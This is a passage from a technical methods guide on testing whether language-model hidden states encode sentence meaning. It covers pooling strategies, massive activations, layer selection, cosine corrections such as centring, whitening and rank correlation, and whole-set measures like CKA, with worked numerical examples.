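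The same property is a problem when word order carries meaning. Before the first layer, "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" consist of the same five word vectors, so their averages are identical and have a cosine of 1. In later layers, attention changes each token's hidden state according to the words before it, so the averages can differ, but only to the extent that the individual states encode who did what to whom. Acevedo and colleagues used no role-swapped pairs, so their higher scores for paraphrases do not measure how much of this information survives averaging. Denning and colleagues did include such pairs, and when they averaged over all tokens, the swapped sentence was still closer to the original than the passive version was.

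*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also supports averaging. It compared English sentences from novels with their Italian translations, again in DeepSeek-V3. The sentences were 40 to 80 tokens long. Using many tokens matched translations much better than using the last token alone, and in deep layers, averaging over more tokens kept improving the match. The researchers conclude that information about meaning is spread across many tokens. But sentences from novels usually differ in topic and vocabulary, so a vector could match a sentence to its translation without encoding who did what.

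### The last token

Keeping only the last token avoids the problem with early tokens, but the resulting vector depends heavily on which token comes last. The active sentence about the lawyer ends in "author", while its passive and the role-swapped sentence both end in "lawyer". Comparing last words could therefore make the passive look closer to the role-swapped sentence than to the active sentence it paraphrases. Ending all three sentences with a full stop gives them the same last token, although the words just before it still differ.

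Springer and colleagues found that last-token vectors did well on their three-sentence sets, but accuracy fell when they added one random token to the end of each sentence. Last-token vectors also did poorly on ordinary benchmark data. In their translation study, Acevedo and colleagues removed the last two tokens of every sentence because these were consistently punctuation, which made the vectors similar for trivial reasons.

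Dasgupta and colleagues prefer the last token, partly because the model predicts the next word directly from it. In an appendix, they compare it with averaging at layer 3 of four models, without using cosine. They first find directions along which the vectors move much more when meaning changes than when only wording changes. They then replace the part of a sentence's vector that lies along those directions with the corresponding part from another sentence, and measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The table gives the divergence in thousandths, with the ratio of the two effects.

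| Model | Pooling | Swap with paraphrase | Swap with changed meaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Average | 1.190 | 65.358 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last token | 0.037 | 0.876 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | Average | 2.501 | 27.186 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | Last token | 0.027 | 1.793 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Average | 0.692 | 38.182 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Last token | 0.087 | 0.445 | 5 |
| Gemma 7B | Average | 1.159 | 8.129 | 7 |
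| Gemma 7B | Last token | 0.108 | 0.355 | 3 |

The table does not clearly favour either averaging or the last token. Dasgupta and colleagues call the last token the conservative choice because swapping in a paraphrase disturbs the output less than it does with averaging. But swapping in a changed meaning also has a much smaller effect with the last token, and the ratio of the two effects is higher for averaging in three of the four models. The table also covers only one early layer, whereas the paper reports the strongest separation between meaning and wording in the middle and late layers.

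### Repeating the sentence or asking for a summary

Springer and colleagues propose a way to average hidden states that avoids the problem of early tokens. They give the model the sentence twice, in a prompt such as "Rewrite the sentence: …, rewritten sentence: …", and average only over the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy. To test this, they compared original sentences with others that began identically, averaging only over the beginning of the second copy. If the model had read each sentence once, these beginnings would have had a cosine of 1 regardless of what followed. With repetition, the original was usually closer to the sentence with the matching ending.

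Repetition improved on a single reading by nearly 10 points on average for Mistral-7B, on a benchmark of tasks such as search, clustering and sentence similarity. It also makes averages robust to the random final token. In a test of shared meaning, however, repetition shows how the model represents a sentence it has already read once, which may differ from how it represents the sentence in ordinary use.

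Another approach is to prompt the model to summarize the sentence. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced PromptEOL, which places the sentence in the template `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "` and keeps the hidden state of the final quotation mark. Since the model has to predict a single word for the whole sentence, that state should concentrate the sentence's meaning. Every input also ends in the same tokens, which removes differences in final punctuation. According to *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024), the method let models from the OPT family match or beat BERT at prompt-based embedding. Variants drop the one-word limit ("can be summarized as") or add a phrase such as "After thinking step by step". *FrameEOL* (2025) adapted the method to represent the type of situation a sentence describes, and *mEOL* (2026) extended it to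 images and vector graphics.

The result can depend strongly on the template. *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* reports an experiment with BERT in which changing one word of the template, without changing the template's meaning, cut the correlation with human similarity ratings from 73.44 to 33.89, where 100 is perfect agreement. Springer and colleagues randomly varied the wording, punctuation and capitalisation of their prompts for a similar reason. A one-word summary also seems poorly suited to testing whether a vector captures who did what to whom, because "rescue" would sum up both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer".

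### The first token and other very large vectors

Averaging token vectors goes badly wrong if one vector is far longer than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates of a few tokens reach values thousands of times the typical size. In Llama 2 7B, two coordinates of the first token averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, while the median coordinate was about 0.2. These values hardly varied across 100 texts. Replacing them with their averages left performance almost unchanged, but setting them to zero destroyed it. The model evidently depends on them as constants, and they contain almost no information about the particular text.

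Those two coordinates give the first token's vector a length of about 3,000. Suppose that each other token has a vector of length 20, roughly what the median implies for Llama 2 7B's 4,096 coordinates. In a seven-token sentence, the other six tokens can then add a vector of length 120 at most. Even if these remainders were at right angles for two sentences, the averages would have a cosine of at least

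3,000² / (3,000² + 120²) ≈ 0.998.

The average would thus measure the first token and very little else. Longer texts reduce the problem but may not remove it.

The large values are present in most of the layers that such tests examine. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear at layers 35 and 36. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. If the average includes the first token, cosines could therefore rise early, stay high through the middle layers and fall at the end, whatever the sentences mean.

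Tamo and colleagues found this pattern for translated prompts, using averages that included the first token. In Qwen3 32B, the cosines between English and most other languages were between 0.95 and 0.99 in the middle layers, while the cosine for Hindi was just under 0.9. The difference between languages suggests that the first token did not fully determine the cosines, but excluding it would show how much of the plateau comes from the content of the prompts.

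Many models add a special marker before the text, and the marker then usually has the large values. If a model adds no marker, the first word of the sentence has them instead. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a closely related pattern, in which later tokens attend heavily to the first token even when it is not a special one. Leaving the first word out of the average would lose part of the sentence, so the researcher can put the same opening token before every sentence and leave that out instead.

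Excluding the first position isn't always enough. Sun and colleagues also found large values at the first full stop or line break in Llama 2 7B, and at punctuation and words such as "and" or "of" in Mistral 7B and several other models. In a single sentence the first full stop is usually the last token, so last-token pooling at a middle layer of Llama 2 7B could return nearly the same vector for every sentence. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the large values to a single coordinate, which triggers them when it rises above or falls below a threshold, depending on the model. Checking the hidden states directly is therefore safer than relying on a list of affected words. A simple check, based on Sun and colleagues' 2024 working definition, is whether any coordinate is both above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The next stage, choosing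 and correcting the measure, deals with coordinates that are large for most tokens.

### Templates, length and padding

Models trained for conversation use input templates that put markers around each message. Software often adds these markers automatically, sometimes with default instructions, and the extra tokens are the same for every input. Suppose a template adds 20 tokens to each of two seven-token sentences. Suppose also that the template's average vector and the two sentences' average vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Averaging over all 27 tokens then gives a cosine of 400/449, or 0.89, even though the cosine between the sentences' own averages is 0. The researcher should therefore locate the sentence within the input and average only its tokens. Last-token pooling has a related problem, because the last token of the input may be the marker that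 opens the model's reply. Using that marker's vector can be reasonable, as with a summary prompt, but the researcher should choose it deliberately.

Sentence length affects the cosine between averaged hidden states even without extra tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the cosine, so sums and averages give the same result. But if every hidden state is the sum of one common vector and an equally long part that varies independently, the varying parts partly cancel, and they cancel more in longer sentences. Under this simple model, unrelated sentences of n tokens have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + 1/n), which is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.95 for twenty. Paraphrase, contrast and unrelated pairs should therefore have similar lengths in tokens. Concatenation requires cutting longer sentences to a common length, which can remove a subject or a negation near the beginning.

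Padding causes errors that are easy to miss. To process several sentences at once, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens until all have the same length. An average must leave these tokens out. Padding after a sentence puts a dummy token in the final position, and padding before it puts one in the first position. A quick check is to run a few sentences both alone and in a batch, and confirm that the pooled vectors agree apart from small rounding differences.

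### Fixing the layer in advance

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances to find a difference between paraphrases and contrast pairs. If each layer had a 5% chance of a false positive and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Neighbouring layers are strongly related, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Reporting only the best layer also exaggerates the effect size, because the highest of many noisy values is partly high by luck.

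Comparing conditions, each at its own best layer, adds another problem. Acevedo and colleagues plot their main similarity scores for every layer. In a further test, they count how often a sentence's paraphrase is among its three nearest neighbors by cosine similarity, but they report only the maximum over layers for each condition. These maxima may come from different layers, so the gap between them may not match the gap at any single layer.

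The researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of sentences and measuring the result on another. Dasgupta and colleagues split the variants of each sentence in half, selecting layers on one half and evaluating on the other. Both halves still come from the same original sentences, so testing on entirely different sentences would be stricter. A layer chosen for one model may not suit another. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, Acevedo and colleagues found that the similarity of paraphrases peaked earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dipped. If there are too few sentences to split, the researcher can plot every layer so that readers can judge whether a result holds across a range of layers or appears at only one.

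### A recommended default

A reasonable default for a first test is to give the model the sentence once and average the hidden states of the sentence's own words. Averaging gave the clearest results for paraphrases and translations in the comparisons above, and giving the sentence once is closest to the model's ordinary use. Every input should have the same opening token and the same final punctuation to keep the surrounding context constant. The average should exclude both, along with template tokens, padding and any other token with extremely large values.

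The researcher should then repeat the test with the last token's vector, using the same ending for every sentence and checking that this token has no extreme values. This vector does not rely on early tokens that lack later context or add up words without regard to order. If the two methods disagree about role-swapped pairs, the report should give both results. When the important difference comes late in the sentence, repeating the sentence in the input is a useful further check. For every version of the test, the researcher should choose the layer using separate sentences and report the results for all other layers too, so that the choice of layer cannot create the finding.

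## Choosing a similarity measure and correcting it

A raw cosine of 0.98 between two pooled vectors may not be evidence of shared meaning. Suppose one sentence has the vector a = (10, 1, 0), and three others have the vectors below.

| Sentence | Vector | Raw cosine with a | Cosine after subtracting (10, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | (10, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated | (10, 0, 1) | 0.990 | 0 |
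| Opposite | (10, −1, 0) | 0.980 | −1 |

All four vectors have a first coordinate of 10 and a length of √101, so the first coordinate adds 100/101, or 0.990, to every cosine. The other two coordinates can shift the total by at most 0.01 in either direction. The opposite sentence's 0.980 is the lowest score that vectors of this kind can have, even though it is close to 1. If (10, 0, 0) is the average vector of a large reference set of sentences, subtracting it leaves each sentence's difference from the average, and the cosines become 0.8, 0 and −1.

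The raw cosines do rank the three sentences correctly. The mistake would be to read meaning into their level.

### Anisotropy and dominant dimensions

Anisotropy is the expected cosine similarity of two vectors drawn at random from the same layer. A researcher estimates it by averaging over many random pairs:

A = (1/n) × the sum of cos(x, y) over n random pairs

If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, A would be about 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this average to individual dimensions. Cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

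cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

so the average of the i-th term over random pairs is dimension i's contribution to A. The contributions of all dimensions add up to A. In the worked example, the first coordinate contributes 0.990 to every pair.

Timkey and van Schijndel applied this to 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four Transformers with 768 dimensions each. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that assign each word a single fixed vector. The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each Transformer.

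| Model | Anisotropy | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% |

If all 768 dimensions contributed equally to cosine similarity, each would supply 0.13%. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. These Transformers date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures are not estimates for current models, but the same decomposition by dimension works for any set of vectors. To test sentences, the researcher would apply it to the pooled vectors of unrelated sentences.

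A dominant dimension does less harm if it has the same value in every sentence, because in the worked example it then raises every cosine by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If it varies from sentence to sentence, it can determine which pairs look most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel checked for this by deleting the dimensions that contributed most to the cosines and correlating the new cosines with the old ones. After they deleted one dimension from BERT's layer 11, cosines computed from the remaining 767 explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original cosines. In the last layer of GPT-2, the figure was 82% after deleting one dimension and 23% after deleting three.

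The values in these dimensions depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input, neither of which has much to do with meaning. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero also barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

### Subtracting the mean

The simplest correction is the centred cosine. With μ as the average vector of the reference set, its formula is

centred cosine(u, v) = cos(u − μ, v − μ)

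Straight-line (Euclidean) distance needs no such subtraction, because μ cancels out of u − v. In the worked example, the distances from a are 0.63 for the paraphrase, 1.41 for the unrelated sentence and 2 for the opposite. But distance also depends on length:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos(u, v)

Doubling both vectors doubles the distance between them but leaves the cosine unchanged. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* traced the growth of distances with depth mainly to longer vectors, so a growing distance between two sentences from layer to layer is weak evidence that the model is separating their meanings. Angle may also be closer to what the model uses late in its computation. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in the late layers of three models, the angle between the states of different tokens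 tracked the similarity of the resulting predictions better than distance did.

Centring removes only what the vectors have in common, so it can fail when a dominant dimension varies between sentences. If the paraphrase's vector is instead (4, 0.8, 0.6) and the reference mean is (8, 0, 0), subtracting the mean gives (2, 1, 0) for a, (−4, 0.8, 0.6) for the paraphrase and (2, 0, 1) for the unrelated sentence. The centred cosine with a is then −0.78 for the paraphrase and 0.8 for the unrelated sentence.

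Timkey and van Schijndel saw a similar failure when they tested corrections against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They represented each word by averaging its vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. Subtracting the mean brought cosines much closer to the ratings in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions had exceptionally high variance.

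### Standardising each dimension

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ over the reference set:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Suppose the three standard deviations in the modified example are 4, 0.5 and 0.5. The standardised vectors are (0.5, 2, 0) for a, (−1, 1.6, 1.2) for the paraphrase and (0.5, 0, 2) for the unrelated sentence. The cosine with a is 0.59 for the paraphrase and 0.06 for the unrelated sentence, so the paraphrase is closer again.

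Standardising was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's test, improving the match to human ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. It also changed their view of the last layers. With raw cosines, this match fell sharply towards the end of the models, and earlier researchers had concluded that late layers lose general information about words. After standardising, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers did, or better. The ratings concerned single words, so the result may not carry over to whole sentences.

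Standardising gives every dimension the same variance, so a coordinate that varies almost entirely because of noise gets as much weight as one that varies because the sentences differ in meaning. It also works one coordinate at a time. If the unwanted variation is a pattern spread over a thousand coordinates, each has an ordinary variance, and standardising leaves the pattern in place. It cannot compensate for word overlap either, since Denning and colleagues got their result for swapped nouns with standardised vectors.

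### Removing leading components

Principal components are the directions, at right angles to one another, along which the reference vectors vary most. If v₁ to v_k are the first k of them, each of length 1, then removing them gives

x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ ((x − μ) · vᵢ) vᵢ, with i running from 1 to k.

All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath proposed for word vectors in 2018, subtracts the mean vector and then removes the top k principal components. They suggested setting k to about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. Unlike standardising each coordinate, this method can remove a pattern spread over many coordinates.

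Godoy Ortiz (2026), in *Meaning Contracts*, applied this correction to 1,200 short sentences in five languages, using versions of Pythia, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 4. The sentences expressed 40 properties, such as being hot, from ten domains. With a few leading components removed, the average cosine was highest for pairs of sentences about the same property, lower for pairs about different properties in the same domain, and lowest for pairs from different domains. This order held across a band of layers in all four models. The leading components had hidden it because they mostly encoded things such as which language a sentence was in.

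The leading components may also carry meaning. In the original worked example, suppose the second coordinate has the highest variance in the reference set. Removing that direction as well as the mean turns both a and its opposite into (0, 0, 0), for which cosine is undefined. The paraphrase becomes (0, 0, 0.6) and the unrelated sentence becomes (0, 0, 1), so their cosine is 1. Removing one direction from a model with thousands of dimensions would lose much less, but it can still remove some meaning.

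The result also depends on k, the number of components removed. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which generally helped but left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 poorly matched to human ratings. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, but no value of k significantly helped the last layer of GPT-2.

### Whitening

Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the reference vectors, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Decompose it as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal of Λ holds their variances. The whitened vector is

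w = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ).

The Euclidean distance between two whitened vectors is called the Mahalanobis distance. It measures a difference relative to how much sentences usually vary in that direction.

Whitening needs many reference sentences. The vectors of N sentences vary along at most N − 1 directions, so the 1,200 sentences in Godoy Ortiz's study could not determine a full covariance matrix for models with 2,048 to 3,072 dimensions. The smallest variances along those directions are also unreliable, and dividing by them magnifies noise. Godoy Ortiz therefore kept only the leading 128 directions for averaged vectors and 256 for last-token vectors.

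Keeping every direction can erase the result completely. Suppose a researcher whitens N test sentences with their own covariance matrix, and their vectors vary along the full N − 1 directions. Stack the whitened vectors as the rows of a matrix Z. Then

ZZᵀ = (N − 1)(I − J/N),

where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Every pair of different sentences therefore has a cosine of exactly −1/(N − 1). With 500 sentences, that is −0.002 for paraphrases, opposites and unrelated pairs alike.

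Whitening can change the conclusion even when the covariance estimate is sound. In Godoy Ortiz's data, exact translations had the smallest whitened distance, but free rewordings, such as "the object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature", were the farthest apart, even farther than sentences from different domains. When the leading components were removed and similarity was measured by cosine, the same rewordings were closer than sentences about different properties. Godoy Ortiz explains that whitening shrinks the high-variance directions that separate concepts and stretches the low-variance directions along which rewordings differ. The order stayed the same when the covariance was estimated from other sentences, so it is not an artefact of whitening the test data with its own covariance.

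Both measures describe the same vectors correctly, but only one would lead a researcher to report that the models place paraphrases together, so the researcher should choose between them before seeing the results. For a first test of invariance, component removal is easier to defend because it keeps the remaining directions at their original scale.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation avoids the reference set altogether. The researcher replaces each coordinate by its rank among the coordinates of the same vector, then correlates the two lists of ranks. With D coordinates, no ties, and δᵢ as the difference between the two ranks of coordinate i, this is Spearman's correlation:

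ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ δᵢ² / (D(D² − 1))

When coordinates are replaced by their ranks, a coordinate of 180 counts only as the highest, no matter how far it is above the next one. Ranking also discards how far apart the other coordinates are. In the original worked example, a and its paraphrase both have ranks (3, 2, 1), which gives a correlation of 1. The unrelated and opposite sentences both have ranks (3, 1, 2), so each has a correlation of 0.5 with a, and the measure cannot distinguish them. Ranking also doesn't fully remove a common vector, because if some coordinates are usually high and others usually low, any two sentences will have similar ranks.

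Ranking improved the match to human ratings in every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often less than standardising or component removal. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, investigated when ranking is worth using by comparing 19 similarity measures on 19 models, including sentence-embedding models and ordinary language models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each measure's score was the rank correlation between its values and human labels for similarity, paraphrase or entailment from seven datasets.

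Parupudi split the models by the share of total variance in the single highest-variance coordinate. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative to cosine improved the score by only 0.001 on average, which was not significant. In the other nine, replacing cosine with rank correlation raised the average score by 0.053, from 0.324. Measures based on absolute rather than squared differences also helped. The benefit was more closely related to how variance was distributed than to how the model was trained. The alternatives helped E5-Mistral, which had concentrated variance despite being trained with a cosine objective, but not multilingual BERT, whose variance was well spread without such training. Most ordinary language models in the study were in the group that gained.

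To test the explanation, Parupudi removed the ten leading components from each model. In the nine concentrated models, cosine's average score rose to 0.417 and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the ten well-spread models, removing the leading components lowered cosine's score by 0.014 because they held useful information, which is direct evidence that a correction can discard meaning.

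The improved scores are still far below the 0.602 that cosine averaged on the well-spread models. The gain was smallest, at 0.030, on the reordered sentences of PAWS. A better measure therefore recovers some information but leaves most of the difficulty with contrast pairs.

Parupudi's check measures variance, while Timkey and van Schijndel's measures contributions to the average cosine, so each can miss a coordinate that the other detects. The first coordinate in the original worked example supplies at least 99% of every cosine but has no variance. A coordinate with an average of zero and a huge variance would add little to the average cosine, yet it could control which pairs look similar. Computing both checks takes little extra work.

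### How the reference set changes the answer

Every correction except ranking depends on the reference sentences. In the first table, the reference mean was (10, 0, 0). If the researcher uses only the four sentences in the example, the mean is (10, 0.2, 0.4), and the centred cosines with a become 0.71 for the paraphrase, −0.71 for the unrelated sentence and −0.71 for the opposite. The cosines for the unrelated and opposite sentences differed by 1 before and are now equal, although the sentence vectors have not changed.

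Centring a pair of vectors on its own average leaves two remainders that point in exactly opposite directions. Their cosine is therefore −1, even for a perfect paraphrase, unless the original vectors are identical. More generally, if N vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own mean, the average cosine between different vectors is −1/(N − 1). This is negligible for 500 sentences, but it is −0.11 for ten.

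The content of the reference set matters regardless of its size. If all its sentences are about rules, subtracting their mean removes much of what sentences about rules have in common. This helps when testing whether a model distinguishes obeying rules from breaking them, but it also removes part of the meaning that "We must carefully observe the rules" shares with its paraphrase. For translated sentences, researchers sometimes subtract a separate mean for each language. If the English reference sentences are about law and the German ones are about sport, this removes information about topic as well as language.

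The reference set should be large, separate from the test sentences, and matched to them in topic, length and language. Both sets should use the same template and pooling. The researcher can check how much the result depends on the reference set by drawing a second one of the same kind and repeating the test. The researcher should choose both the correction and the layer using sentences that are not part of the final result, and should still report the raw cosines.

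### Can cosine be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They studied linear models of the kind used in recommender systems, which give each user and each item a vector and predict the user's interest from the dot product. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiplying the second coordinate of every item by 0.1 and of every user by 10 leaves all the user-item dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, but it raises the cosine between the two items to 0.98. Swapping the two factors gives a cosine of −0.98.

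The training objective determines whether the dimensions of the learned vectors can be rescaled freely. Training usually adds a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices of learned parameters, rescaling does not change the objective, so the cosines are arbitrary. Penalising the user and item vectors separately fixes the scale, up to rotations that do not affect cosine. Steck and colleagues note that uniquely determined cosines are not necessarily the best measure of meaning. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and found that equally valid scalings gave very different similarities between items.

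They expect similar or larger problems in deep models but do not demonstrate them. The exact argument does not apply to the hidden states of most current Transformers. Before each attention or feed-forward step, these models divide the hidden state by a measure of its overall size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Rescaling one coordinate changes the overall size by a different factor for each input, so adjusting the later weights cannot exactly undo the change.

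However, vectors taken after the learned weights are applied can have their coordinates rescaled without affecting the model's output. For example, doubling one of those weights and halving the matching entries in every matrix that uses the result changes the cosines but not the output. Some software returns the last layer's hidden states in this form, so a researcher using that layer should check whether theirs does.

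A weaker version of the objection applies to all hidden states. Cosine gives larger coordinates more weight, but a coordinate's size is a poor guide to how much the model uses it, because later weights can offset differences in size. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* attributes the problem to the training objective and proves that the ambiguity disappears when embeddings are constrained to length 1. This result applies to embedding models trained under that constraint, but ordinary language models are trained to predict the next token, not to make the angles between their hidden states reflect similarity of meaning.

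One way around the problem is to compare what the vectors produce. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) measures a hidden state by its effect on the vocabulary scores. If W is the matrix that turns a hidden state into those scores, the length of v becomes ‖Wv‖, and the corresponding cosine is

cos(Wu, Wv) = uᵀWᵀWv / (‖Wu‖ ‖Wv‖).

Rescaling the states and making the opposite change to W leaves this value unchanged. For their models, Steck and colleagues similarly recommend mapping the vectors back to the original data before comparing them. A middle layer's hidden state, however, still passes through many layers before the model applies W. Those layers may use information about who did what to whom that barely affects the scores from applying W immediately, so this measure would underweight that information.

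### Comparing whole sets of sentences

Cosine compares one pair of vectors at a time. A whole-set measure takes two matrices with one row per sentence, such as the vectors of the original sentences and those of their paraphrases in the same order, and returns a single number. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) benchmarked 24 such measures for comparing neural networks, and they stress that no general ground truth exists for how similar two sets of vectors are. In a paraphrase test, both sets come from the same model, and the measure compares how the original sentences relate to one another with how their paraphrases do.

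Neighbour-rank similarity, which Acevedo and colleagues use, looks at nearest neighbours. Let A be the set of original vectors and B the set of paraphrase vectors. For each sentence i, rank all the other sentences in A by their distance from i, and let r^A(i, j) be the rank of sentence j, so that the nearest neighbour has rank 1. Do the same in B. Write a(i) for the nearest neighbour of i in A and b(i) for its nearest neighbour in B. Then

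similarity = 1 − (1/N²) [ Σᵢ r^B(i, a(i)) + Σᵢ r^A(i, b(i)) ].

Suppose the nearest neighbour of "We must carefully observe the rules" among the originals is a sentence about respecting the law. The first sum then includes a rank for how close the paraphrases of those two sentences are, relative to the other paraphrases. If they are also nearest neighbours, the rank is 1. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected rank is N/2, each sum comes to N²/2, and the similarity is 0.

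Adding the same vector to every sentence's vector does not change the distances between them, so it does not change their ranking by distance. But Acevedo and colleagues scale the vectors to length 1 before measuring distance, and a component that the vectors share before scaling can still change the ranks. They also clip activations at their 5th and 95th percentiles to limit extreme values.

Representational similarity analysis uses the similarities between all pairs, not only the nearest neighbours. It correlates the N(N − 1)/2 pairwise similarities within A with the corresponding ones within B. These similarities are often cosines, so dominant dimensions can distort them too. A high correlation may also reflect broad structure that any competent model would have. *From Associations to Activations* found that similarities shared with other language models explained a large part of the geometry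 in each model it examined.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products. Let X and Y be the two matrices after subtracting each column's mean. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This equals the cosine between the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, treated as two long vectors. Because it uses squared dot products, a few high-variance directions can determine the result. Acevedo and colleagues avoid CKA because earlier studies found that it gave very weak signals in high dimensions. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, add that it suits correspondences that a linear transformation can express, whereas the sets of vectors in a deep network may be strongly curved.

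None of these three measures directly compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. If each paraphrase's vector is the negative of the original's, every sentence and its paraphrase have a cosine of −1. But the distances and similarities within each set are identical, so neighbour-rank similarity reaches its maximum and the other two measures equal 1. If instead all the vectors share a huge constant component and the rest is random, every pair has a cosine near 1 while neighbour-rank similarity is about 0. A high score on a whole-set measure therefore means that the relations among sentences are preserved when they are reworded, though each sentence's vector may still change.

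Similarity measures computed over a whole set of sentences need contrasting sentences as much as cosine does. For example, the set could include both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", each with its own paraphrase.

### How sample size biases these measures

A cosine between two given vectors does not depend on how many other sentences the researcher has collected, unless a correction uses them. Whole-set scores do. Even when every nearest neighbour matches, each rank in the formula for neighbour-rank similarity is 1, so the two sums add up to 2N and the score is

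1 − 2N/N² = 1 − 2/N.

The maximum is 0.8 for 10 sentences, 0.98 for 100 and 0.999 for the roughly 2,000 in Acevedo and colleagues' main experiments. Umar and Laio divide by N(N − 1) instead of N² when they calculate the underlying quantity, which gives a similar maximum.

Small samples also make the score noisy. If the sets are unrelated and the ranks are treated as independent, the score's standard deviation is about 0.4/√N, or 0.09 for 20 sentences and 0.009 for 2,000. Adding sentences also changes the comparison, because each sentence's nearest neighbour becomes more similar to it. Among 20 sentences, the nearest neighbour may share only a broad topic with the original, while among 2,000 it may differ from it in only one detail.

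The bias in CKA runs the other way and can be much larger. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with d columns each, so that they have nothing in common. The expected value of ‖XᵀY‖² is about Nd², while ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ is about Nd² + N²d. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d / (N + d).

With 4,096 dimensions and 500 sentences, two unrelated sets of vectors would have a CKA of about 0.89. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions than they have coordinates, which reduces this bias, but a high CKA from a few hundred sentences is still weak evidence. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out each sentence's product with itself, removes most of the bias. For any whole-set measure, the researcher should use the same number of sentences in every condition, drawing random subsets from the larger sets.

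## Setting baselines and scoring the result

Once the researcher has chosen the sentences, pooling and measure, the test produces a table of cosines. Each row is for one anchor, the original sentence that the researcher compares with the others. The columns give the anchor's cosine with a paraphrase and with one or more controls, such as an unrelated sentence or a contrast sentence.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that absolute similarities are hard to interpret in spaces with many dimensions, so they ask whether a sentence is closer to its match than to a non-match. Three scores make this comparison in different ways.

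### Gap, win rate and rank

Let xᵢ be one of N anchors, pᵢ its paraphrase and cᵢ its control. The gap is the average difference between the two cosines:

gap = (1/N) Σᵢ [cos(xᵢ, pᵢ) − cos(xᵢ, cᵢ)]

Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. At each layer, they subtracted the average cosine of non-matching pairs from the average for translation pairs. The raw cosines were high, but subtracting this baseline showed that translations stood out most from non-matching pairs in the middle layers.

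A gap of 0.05 may be large in a layer where all cosines lie between 0.9 and 1, and small where they range from −0.2 to 0.8. When cosines crowd towards 1, the Fisher transformation spreads them out:

z = ½ ln[(1 + cos) / (1 − cos)]

The Fisher z-transformation turns an increase in cosine from 0.98 to 0.99 into an increase of 0.35, but an increase from 0.50 to 0.51 into one of 0.013. Denning and colleagues applied it to their cosines before averaging them.

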